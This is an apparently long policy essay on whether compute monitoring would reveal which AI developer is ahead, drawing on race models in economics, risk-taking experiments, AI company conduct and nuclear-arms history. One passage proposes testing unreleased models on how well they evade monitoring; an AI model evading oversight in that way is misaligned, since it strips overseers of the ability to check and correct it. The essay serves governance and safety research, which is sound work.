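Much of the information that people fear compute monitoring would reveal is already public. Competitors can test each model once it is released, and Epoch AI lists capability scores by company and date. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that is still growing, used such scores, without a count of operations, to work out each company's pace. It found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up.

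Public scores are much less informative about models that a company has not released. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. By November Anthropic also had an internal model that scored 186.3. Its public Fable models gained about 1.9 points a month between June and November. At that rate, the internal model was three to four months ahead of anything a competitor could test. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, but its score is unknown, so either company might be months ahead or they might be level.

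Public tests may also become less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Competitors would then depend more on other evidence, including compute.

However, a compute report might not have revealed Anthropic's internal model. Nesov guesses that the model's gains could come from more efficient pretraining rather than greater size. If so, its operation count would have looked ordinary. Monitoring therefore adds least when commercial developers already know a lot about their rivals, and even when they know little, the compute figure may not reflect the most important change.

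A secret government project releases nothing, so chips, power and buildings may be the only evidence that it exists. Finding them would reveal something about both the government's position in the race and its conduct. But such a project becomes easier to hide as models need fewer operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days while drawing about 35 megawatts. Those 25,000 chips are under 6% of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in 2024 and 2025.

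A project of that size would still need good methods. If it could steal them or read about them, it would need only the 25,000 chips. Discovering them itself would require additional chips for experiments, which could use far more compute than the final run.

### What this does to compute limits

Compute figures are an unreliable guide to who is ahead, so developers have less reason to react to them. That somewhat weakens the worry that monitoring will inflame a race, but it also makes it harder to restrain AI by limiting compute. A check can prove that a developer kept its runs below an agreed number of operations, but not that the developer has stopped advancing, which a rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs to know before it stops too.

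The problem predates Kaplan's figures. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that new AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs produce better models, even as developers were turning to other techniques. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, but a regulator who counted operations would have missed much of the improvement.

backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share algorithmic progress, on the reasoning that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use it dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than its planners thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that a pause under the plan could not last as long.

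Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5 and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov expects Anthropic's delayed run to use around 1.5 × 10^27, which would exceed even a fairly loose limit. These figures are guesses, and Nesov's previous guess was about four times too high, but the argument holds as long as the most dangerous models still take the most compute.

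Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that a more efficient method lets more developers reach a given level of capability, but also lets the biggest spenders go further with the compute they have. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow. On this view, watching the largest users of compute still gives governments early warning of dangerous capabilities and time to prepare defences before they spread.

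In their model, everyone has equal access to better methods. This is reasonable over several years, since methods leak, but much less so over the few months that might decide a race. Compute can therefore be a good guide to which ten companies in the world need watching without showing reliably which of the top two is ahead. This suits a regulator quite well, because it can use compute figures for oversight without close rivals learning much about each other.

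A fixed limit would still weaken every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 凤凰网. At that rate, the reduction would offset little more than a year of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and it would eventually cover many ordinary companies.

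In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the total compute that a company uses to improve capabilities. This addresses Kaplan's point because it restricts the experiments that produce better methods as well as the final run. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies gain little by relabelling such work. Enforcing the limit would be difficult because inspectors would have to see what each job was for. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could later move its compute back to capabilities and catch up quickly. They have a similar worry about limits on loss, under which unused algorithmic discoveries would pile up, but still think such limits would be better than nothing.

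Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what models can do once all their training is finished, including how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test unreleased models. Limits based on those measurements would be harder to get around than a limit on compute. But anyone who saw the measurements would also learn which developer was ahead, far more accurately than from any count of chips.

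## Whether developers who learn they are behind take more risk

A developer that learns it is behind might give up, work harder, or take a gamble it would otherwise have avoided. Economists were studying these choices long before the current AI race, mostly in models of patents and prizes, and their models support both giving up and gambling.

### Giving up

In a patent race, the first company to finish an invention takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that each need to complete a fixed number of research steps. In every period, a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only when the period ends.

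A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out because it would still be behind after taking two steps to the leader's one, and the leader can sprint if it has to. The leader then slows to the less expensive pace because it no longer has a competitor. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint.

A firm that is one step behind may give up or sprint. Suppose the prize is worth 20, taking one step costs 1, and sprinting two steps costs 3. The leader has three steps to go and its rival has four. By the paper's equations, the rival gives up 89% of the time and sprints 11% of the time, while the leader sprints 57% of the time in case the rival does.

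In this model, a firm that is behind has a chance only because the leader finds out too late to respond when that firm speeds up. As the delay shrinks, a firm that is even slightly behind gives up, and the firms compete only when they are exactly level. Faster monitoring of a rival's position therefore ends races sooner in the model.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about the technology and finds that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. But a firm that falls behind may not give up. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) cites a 2004 model by Hörner in which firms invest most when they are either far ahead or well behind.

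These models cover how much firms spend and include no choice about safety. They are still relevant to safety, since a leader that has slowed to a pace that requires less spending has time for tests. Their results also fit Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that close races are more worrying. It is less clear that an AI developer that falls behind would drop out. A company that comes second in AI can still earn a great deal, and a government that fears its rival may refuse to stop whatever the consequences.

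### Gambling

The firms in the patent models can only go faster or slower. If a laggard can also choose a riskier method, it may prefer that to giving up. Suppose the leader has finished its work and the laggard has one move left. A safe step adds 1 to the laggard's progress. A gamble has a 25% chance of adding 3 and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds only 0.75 on average. Whoever is ahead after this move wins everything.

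| Laggard trails by | Chance of winning with the safe step | Chance of winning with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

A developer that is behind takes more risk only when the gap is moderate. If the gap is small, the safe step is enough, and if it is very large, even a risky step doesn't help. Stafford and colleagues describe much the same behavior in hostile developers that are behind.

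Publishing the gap can make gambling more or less common. Suppose the laggard knows only that it trails by either 0.5 or 2, and thinks both equally likely. The safe step wins half the time and the gamble a quarter of the time, so the laggard plays safe. If a regulator publishes the gap, the laggard will gamble whenever the gap is 2, which is half the time. But if the gamble worked 60% of the time, an uninformed laggard would always gamble, and publishing the gap would halve the amount of gambling. So disclosure does harm in this example when the gamble is so unlikely to work that the laggard would take it only if it knew it was far behind.

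The laggard also has reason to gamble only if a failure would not harm it too much. Suppose it gains 100 by winning and loses 40 if the gamble fails. With a 25% chance of success, its expected gain is 25 and its expected loss is 30, so it would rather lose the race safely. A developer would have this reason to hold back if it expected an AI disaster to ruin it too, but not if it expected only a recall and some bad press.

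### Weightlifters who know their rank

Weightlifting offers unusually good evidence on whether real competitors behave like this, because athletes have to announce the weight they will try to lift. A heavier weight is a bigger risk, so researchers can see how much risk an athlete takes separately from whether the lift succeeds. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts, and a public board shows every attempt and its outcome.

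They compared the same athlete at different ranks within one competition. Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell. An athlete in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than when in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between one attempt and the next. (A simpler estimate, which ignores how rank depends on earlier lifts, gives 0.9 kg.) Risk-taking fell back to the leader's level somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the method.

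This is the same hump as in the table, with most of the risk-taking by people who are behind but still in contention. The distance between competitors mattered as well as their rank. Athletes announced weights 1.2 kg heavier when the competitor just above them was close and the one just below was far away, and 1.2 kg lighter in the reverse case.

The extra risk was small. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so being in sixth place lowered an athlete's chance by roughly 2 percentage points, in a sport where second and third attempts succeed between 32% and 57% of the time. A failed lift also does little damage, because the athlete's earlier lifts still count and nobody else is harmed. Weightlifting is therefore a poor guide to how much risk an AI developer would take.

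An athlete attempting the same weight was at least 10% more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which Genakos and Pagliero attributed to pressure. If something similar happens in AI, a laboratory that everyone knows is ahead might make more mistakes without choosing to take any risk.

Genakos and Pagliero conclude that revealing relative performance leads athletes just behind the leaders to take greater risks. Their data can't quite establish this, because the ranking was public in every competition. The data show only that athletes take different risks at different known ranks. If the ranking were hidden, athletes in sixth place might take less risk and those in first place more, so total risk might hardly change.

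### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people compete in a race explicitly about safety. Participants recruited online were paired as rival companies, and each chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned about 1.4 points more per round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company ahead at the end won 100 points.

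Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, in which the player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player with a maximum of 90% who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and then won had a 45% chance of ending with nothing.

The predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had added the 10% group later, and it did play Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the discussion support this one.)

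Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the clearest was that participants imitated their rivals. Among participants who had just played Safe and were in an average position, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

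The effect of position, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of position and of the rival's last choice both narrowly miss significance at the 5% level.

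The direction of the effect also depends on what has just happened. Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the coefficients add up to slightly more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. In a version that pools all situations, leaders also played Unsafe slightly more, although that difference isn't significant either. Some of this is probably because people who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the title, which is that when both players had been careful, the one who was behind was somewhat more likely to stop being careful.

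Even that may not come from a fear of losing. The setback could strike only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe and collect the extra points at no risk. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety for a similar reason. Players who were behind in this experiment might have been taking a risk to win or just collecting the extra points, and the data don't separate the two motives.

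For compute monitoring, the experiment's biggest limitation is that every participant saw the rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so it didn't test what happens when a hidden gap becomes visible. Testing that would require a second group who raced without seeing the rival's progress. A player's setback also never hurt the rival, so the experiment couldn't show whether participants would risk other people's safety. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect, because each choice was partly a response to everything that came before.

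Imitation is still the experiment's strongest finding, as a visible Unsafe choice was followed by more Unsafe choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, information about conduct helps rivals to stop. Seeing a rival's conduct can apparently encourage either carelessness or restraint, depending on what the rival did.

### Choosing when to reveal progress

Neither the weightlifting data nor the experiment compares a race where competitors can see the gap between them with one where they can't. Theorists who study prize contests make that comparison, because a contest's organiser can decide whether to publish a leaderboard.

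Bimpikis and colleagues model two competitors in a project with two stages. Nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. News that one competitor has finished it encourages the other, because the goal can be reached, but also discourages it, because it has fallen behind.

How discouraging depends on the prize. Suppose work costs 1 a year, the first stage takes half a year on average, the second takes two years, and both competitors discount future rewards at 10% a year. With the first stage done, the leader carries on for any final prize worth at least 2. The laggard carries on only for

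2 × (1 + (2 × 0.5 + 0.1)/2) = 3.1.

If the prize is between 2 and 3.1, a laggard quits when it sees the leader finish the first stage. If the prize is above 3.1, the laggard keeps working, now knowing that the first stage is possible.

The paper then compares disclosure policies that cost the organiser the same on average, assuming that the final prize under a public leaderboard is large enough to keep the competitor who is behind from quitting. A project is more likely to succeed if the organiser reveals nothing until the end, because competitors give up sooner when a leaderboard shows that neither has made progress. But projects that do succeed finish faster with a leaderboard, because competitors who see a rival make progress learn that the work can be done and don't quit. Delaying disclosure for a well-chosen period is always better than a public leaderboard. It is also better than full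 secrecy when the second stage is slow enough and the competitors are doubtful enough about the first.

*Contests for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, also makes a case for secrecy. In their model, an organiser often does better by hiding progress and sharing the prize than by running a public, winner-takes-all contest.

A contest organiser wants competitors to try as hard as possible, but an AI regulator may want developers to take their time, so a disclosure policy that is good for a contest could be bad for safety. A regulator who wanted to avoid provoking a developer that is behind would worry most about news that a hard step is possible, since this brings doubtful competitors back into the race. Competitors would learn little about that from a count of training operations, but a lot from a leap in a benchmark or a rumour of a mathematical breakthrough like the one that set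 off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

### What AI companies have done

AI companies have found themselves behind several times, usually because a competitor released a better product. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff after Google's Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT's position. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025).

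Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Decoder's *Altman memo* adds that OpenAI brought forward the launch of a new reasoning model. A week later, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said at a Fortune conference that a big part of the effort was trying to make the models improve faster (Fortune, 2025).

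All of this is evidence of faster work, but not of less safe work. OpenAI moved people from some projects to others, much as the firms in the patent models pay more to take two steps. One of the projects it delayed, autonomous agents, arguably carries more risk than a chatbot. An earlier launch may leave less time for testing, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test.

Reports about testing time more closely match the danger in the race models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months previously. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That could be true, and time is only a rough measure of how well a company has tested a model. But the testers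 thought the evaluations had become less thorough.

OpenAI was one of the leading developers at the time, with several rivals close behind, so the case fits the leader under pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe at least as well as it fits a laggard with nothing to lose. No company has yet clearly behaved as the theory of gambling describes, by learning that it was well behind and then dropping safeguards it had kept while it was level with its rivals.

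There is no public case of a developer taking more risk because it learned it was behind, but this is weak reassurance because companies keep such decisions private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Staff also accuse managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These complaints are serious, but they concern competition in general and don't show how either company reacted to learning its rank.

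Companies have also delayed in the middle of a close race. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run two months later, but its public model led on the company's own index, so it was better placed than most to wait. OpenAI's decision is harder to attribute to a comfortable lead, and it suggests that a strong enough warning about a particular model can outweigh competitive pressure.

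Some delays happen because a government asks for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it first limited the model to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive that restricted access to two Anthropic models. Such cases are weak evidence of how a company would behave by itself, but government requests can protect testing time whether or not a company thinks it is winning.

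### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have stated in advance how a rival's actions could change their safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

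This policy allows the kind of imitation seen in the experiment, but only under some conditions. It depends on a rival's conduct, so being behind is not enough. Compute monitoring could show OpenAI that a rival had trained a large model but not whether the model had safeguards, which an audit of the rival could show. Finding safeguards would remove OpenAI's excuse to relax its own, while finding none would give it one, although a regulator who learned the same thing could act against the rival first.

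Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under its new policy, the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The reasoning is that a company that stops while others are ahead loses its influence and makes nobody safer.

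Under a promise like this, a company that learned it was behind would no longer have to delay, even if it had been willing to while it was unsure, but the leader could no longer say that it couldn't tell who was ahead. A delay by the leader slows the frontier most, so such a promise might work better if outsiders could measure the gap. Operation counts would be a poor way to measure it, and if the measurement put the wrong company in front, the real leader would not have to delay.

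## What revealing capabilities did in the nuclear competition

Governments have opened many of their archives on the nuclear competition, so historians know far more about it than about the AI industry. In several episodes, a government misjudged how far its rival had progressed and later learned the truth, so historians can compare its actions before and after. Emery-Xu and colleagues use some of these episodes to illustrate their race model.

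### The race against Germany

The United States started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely because scientists feared that Germany would get there first. Nobody in Washington or London knew how far the Germans had got. German officials had decided by mid-1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

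In November 1944, before the Manhattan Project had finished its work, an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month because he no longer saw a reason for it. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued at full speed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and speed here. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the government pressed on partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. That may be true of the early years, but the first test took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the team's calculations had also shown that ignition was very unlikely.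 Uncertainty about Germany is therefore a much better explanation for the project's start than for its final risks.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and would give way in disputes. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

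American estimates of Soviet launchers fell after satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. The national intelligence estimate was 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, and 10 to 25 in a new estimate on 21 September. Even the September estimate was too high. According to the count Emery-Xu and colleagues use, the Soviet Union had 4 missiles and the United States had 40.

The United States had therefore been ahead while it believed it was behind. President Eisenhower had suspected this because American spy planes had found no large missile bases. But he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights, so the public and most of Congress kept believing in the missile gap.

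The United States kept building missiles after its officials learned that they were ahead. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. In March President Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and twice the production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. The ICBM force passed 1,000 in the middle of the decade and levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. About 96% of that force was therefore added after officials knew that the country was ahead.

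The better figures may still have limited the programme, since Air Force commanders had wanted thousands of missiles. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) reports that White House advisers told Kennedy 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the fewest he could propose without Congress savaging him. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) also attributes the size of the force mainly to bargaining within the government. By 1961 the missile programme had factories, budgets and supporters that did not depend on the estimate that had helped create them.

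Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had proved its boasts, because the United States would then have seen that it could not catch up. This is doubtful because the United States was much richer, and a proven Soviet lead in weapons that could destroy American cities would have given it a strong reason to spend more.

The Soviet Union, which really was behind, took the clearer risk with safety. Its engineers were hurrying to finish the R-16, a missile it could deploy in much larger numbers than its first. On 24 October 1960 a prototype developed faults on the launch pad. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, describes how technicians repaired the rocket with its fuel still aboard instead of draining it first. The rocket exploded and killed dozens of people, by most accounts around a hundred,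 including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, which probably added to the pressure. But the missile race was not the only cause, because the managers also wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution in November.

### Sputnik and other public demonstrations

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Each country had known about the other's satellite programme, but Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and did not make speed a priority until after the launch. The first American attempt, in December, exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras, and a second rocket put a satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

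The public demonstration clearly made the side that felt behind work harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and treat the space race as a "race to the bottom" between close rivals. There is less evidence that the hurry reduced safety. The December failure injured nobody, and the rocket that succeeded in January was an Army design that had flown well in 1956. Part of how the United States sped up was by dropping its preference for a less military rocket.

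The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not how many such rockets it had. That uncertainty did more harm than the revelation itself, because American officials assumed the worst about the number, and fear of a missile gap grew from their guesses.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast these two cases with two calmer ones. South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries that are openly far behind the nuclear powers do not try to catch up.

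| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa: low risk | ICBMs: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The four cases fit the model neatly, but each has another explanation. South Africa's neighbours could not have raced it to a bomb, and its programme was not well hidden, since the Soviet Union watched it closely and found the test site. Treaty members get help with civilian nuclear power and face retaliation if they cheat, so they have reasons to hold back besides the size of the gap. The table is best read as an illustration of the model, because the model's designers chose the cases and judged the risks themselves.

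### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, a month after the new intelligence estimate, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that the Soviet Union was behind. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The two countries were in a dispute over Berlin, and the Kennedy administration wanted to show that it knew Khrushchev was bluffing.

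Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. From the speech he learned that the Americans knew too, as did their allies, China, and every other government he had been trying to impress. He could no longer rely on bluffing to make up for the missiles he lacked.

Seven months later, in May 1962, Soviet leaders decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They planned 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, when the Soviet Union had only a few dozen launchers at home that could reach the United States. This was a much faster but much more dangerous way to close the gap than building more ICBMs. The plan also depended on secrecy until the missiles were ready. It looks very much like a gamble by a country that was behind and had just had its weakness exposed. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have "equalized what the West likes to call 'the balance of power'".

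But the same memoirs give the defence of Cuba as the main reason. The United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. It had also placed missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), treats Khrushchev's wish to save the Cuban revolution as the most important motive. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), find the missile balance and the Berlin dispute more convincing explanations.

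If the missile balance did matter, the effect of the speech is hard to separate from the effect of the Soviet Union being behind. Before the speech exposed his weakness, Khrushchev already had reason to want missiles near the United States. The speech made the matter urgent because he could no longer get the same result by boasting. It was probably one of several causes of the deployment, and no document shows that it was necessary.

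Silence would also have been risky. If the speech had not exposed Soviet weakness, Khrushchev might have pressed harder over Berlin, and a frightened United States might have built even more missiles. The speech did not cause the first easing of the Berlin crisis, however, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement four days earlier. After withdrawing its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union built a large force at home and passed the United States in number of ICBMs around 1970.

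### What inspectors see besides the weapons

The harm described so far comes from information about position. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a danger that arises even when inspectors want only information about conduct. To check that a country has no forbidden weapons, they have to enter its bases and factories, where they may also learn how to attack it.

Two rivals could both gain by stopping an arms race, as they could by pausing AI development, but each fears that the other would secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it, so if rivals still don't agree to stop, inspection must have some drawback.

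Suppose there is a total of 120 to share if two countries keep the peace. If they fight or race, the stronger gets 90, the weaker gets 10, and they waste 20. In a deal, the weaker country promises not to arm and gets up to the whole 20 as a reward. It could cheat at a cost of 1, with a 10% chance of gaining a new weapon that would raise its share from 10 to 70. If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability q, the weaker country keeps its promise when

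(chance that cheating succeeds or is caught) × (reward from the deal) ≥ (expected gain from cheating)

(0.1 + 0.9q) × 20 ≥ 0.1 × 60 − 1

which holds when q is at least one-sixth. If the weapon would raise its share to 100 instead of 70, q has to be at least one-third. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises with the value of the forbidden weapon and with how quickly a country could build it.

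The deal must also be worth at least as much to the inspecting country as an attack. If q is a half, the weaker country needs a share of about 19 to stay honest, assuming that it still gets 10 if caught, which leaves 101 for the stronger country. An attack was worth 90 to the stronger country before the inspections. If the inspectors' findings about radar, troop numbers or the leader's movements raise that to more than 101, the stronger country does better by attacking. This security requirement limits how much inspectors may see.

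A deal is possible only if the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating is below the maximum the inspected state will accept. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the inspectors could look harder. Coe and Vaynman conclude that secrecy about weapons prevents agreements mainly where forbidden weapons and other secrets are in the same place.

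Their most striking case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to block inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether inspections would threaten the government's survival. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

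The recordings show that Iraq's fear of spying was more than an excuse. But Iraq also had a second reason to refuse permanent inspection, because Coe and Vaynman report that it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. They therefore go too far in saying that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could see the work, so no one needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and checking them would have required inspectors to visit. Britain refused such visits, partly because inspectors would have discovered how little it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while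 other countries did not know. The British also feared that France would stop relying on their promise to defend it.

Britain in 1932 and the Soviet Union in 1961 both depended on others overestimating them. Inspections that seem harmless to a strong country can therefore look very dangerous to a weak one, even if it is not cheating.

Together, the arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented, and some of the negotiations might have failed even with better inspection.

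New technology, such as small satellites or AI that analyses images, could help or hurt. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) asks whether a new tool lets a country watch without its rival's help, whether the two sides can show each other that it collects only what they agreed, and whether it makes weapons easier or harder to hide. A better camera helps with the first but may fail the second, because it also photographs everything around the weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

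Better surveillance can also weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missiles protect a country because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in one attack. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and data analysis may make both visible. A country would then no longer be able to guarantee retaliation, even though its rival had learned nothing new about how many weapons it had.

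### When an estimate sets off an attack

Information about a rival's progress can also lead a government to attack before the rival finishes. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a country that is developing a nuclear weapon and a stronger country that monitors it. The programme has two stages, and the stronger country only sometimes learns which stage the programme is in. It would rather put off war during the first stage. It attacks once it has proof of the second stage, or once it has gone so long without news that it fears the programme has reached that stage.

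Better monitoring therefore prevents mistaken attacks on programmes that are still far from a bomb, but it also catches more of the programmes that are close. Suppose a programme in its second stage has a 20% chance of success in each period, and the watcher attacks only when it has proof. If the watcher has a 10% chance per period of discovering that the programme has reached this stage, it attacks 29% of the time and the programme succeeds 71% of the time. If its chance of discovery rises to 50%, it attacks 67% of the time.

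The result reverses when the watcher is nervous. If it attacks after any single period without news, and each stage has a 20% chance of success per period, the same improvement in monitoring raises the programme's chance of success from about 4% to 7%, because the watcher more often learns that the programme is still in its first stage and waits. Bas and Coe find that the first pattern is more common, and that better monitoring usually makes wars better founded and more frequent.

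Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports evidence on nuclear programmes since the Second World War. Attacks followed about 6% of estimates that a programme was within four years of success and 1.9% of estimates that it was further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack after the shorter estimates.

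These percentages are small, so an alarming estimate alone seldom leads to war. In two of the best-known attacks, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, even though Bas and Coe classify neither programme as close to success. Israel may have acted early because a reactor is safer to destroy before it starts running. A government's decision to attack can depend on when the target is vulnerable as well as on how close its rival is to a weapon.

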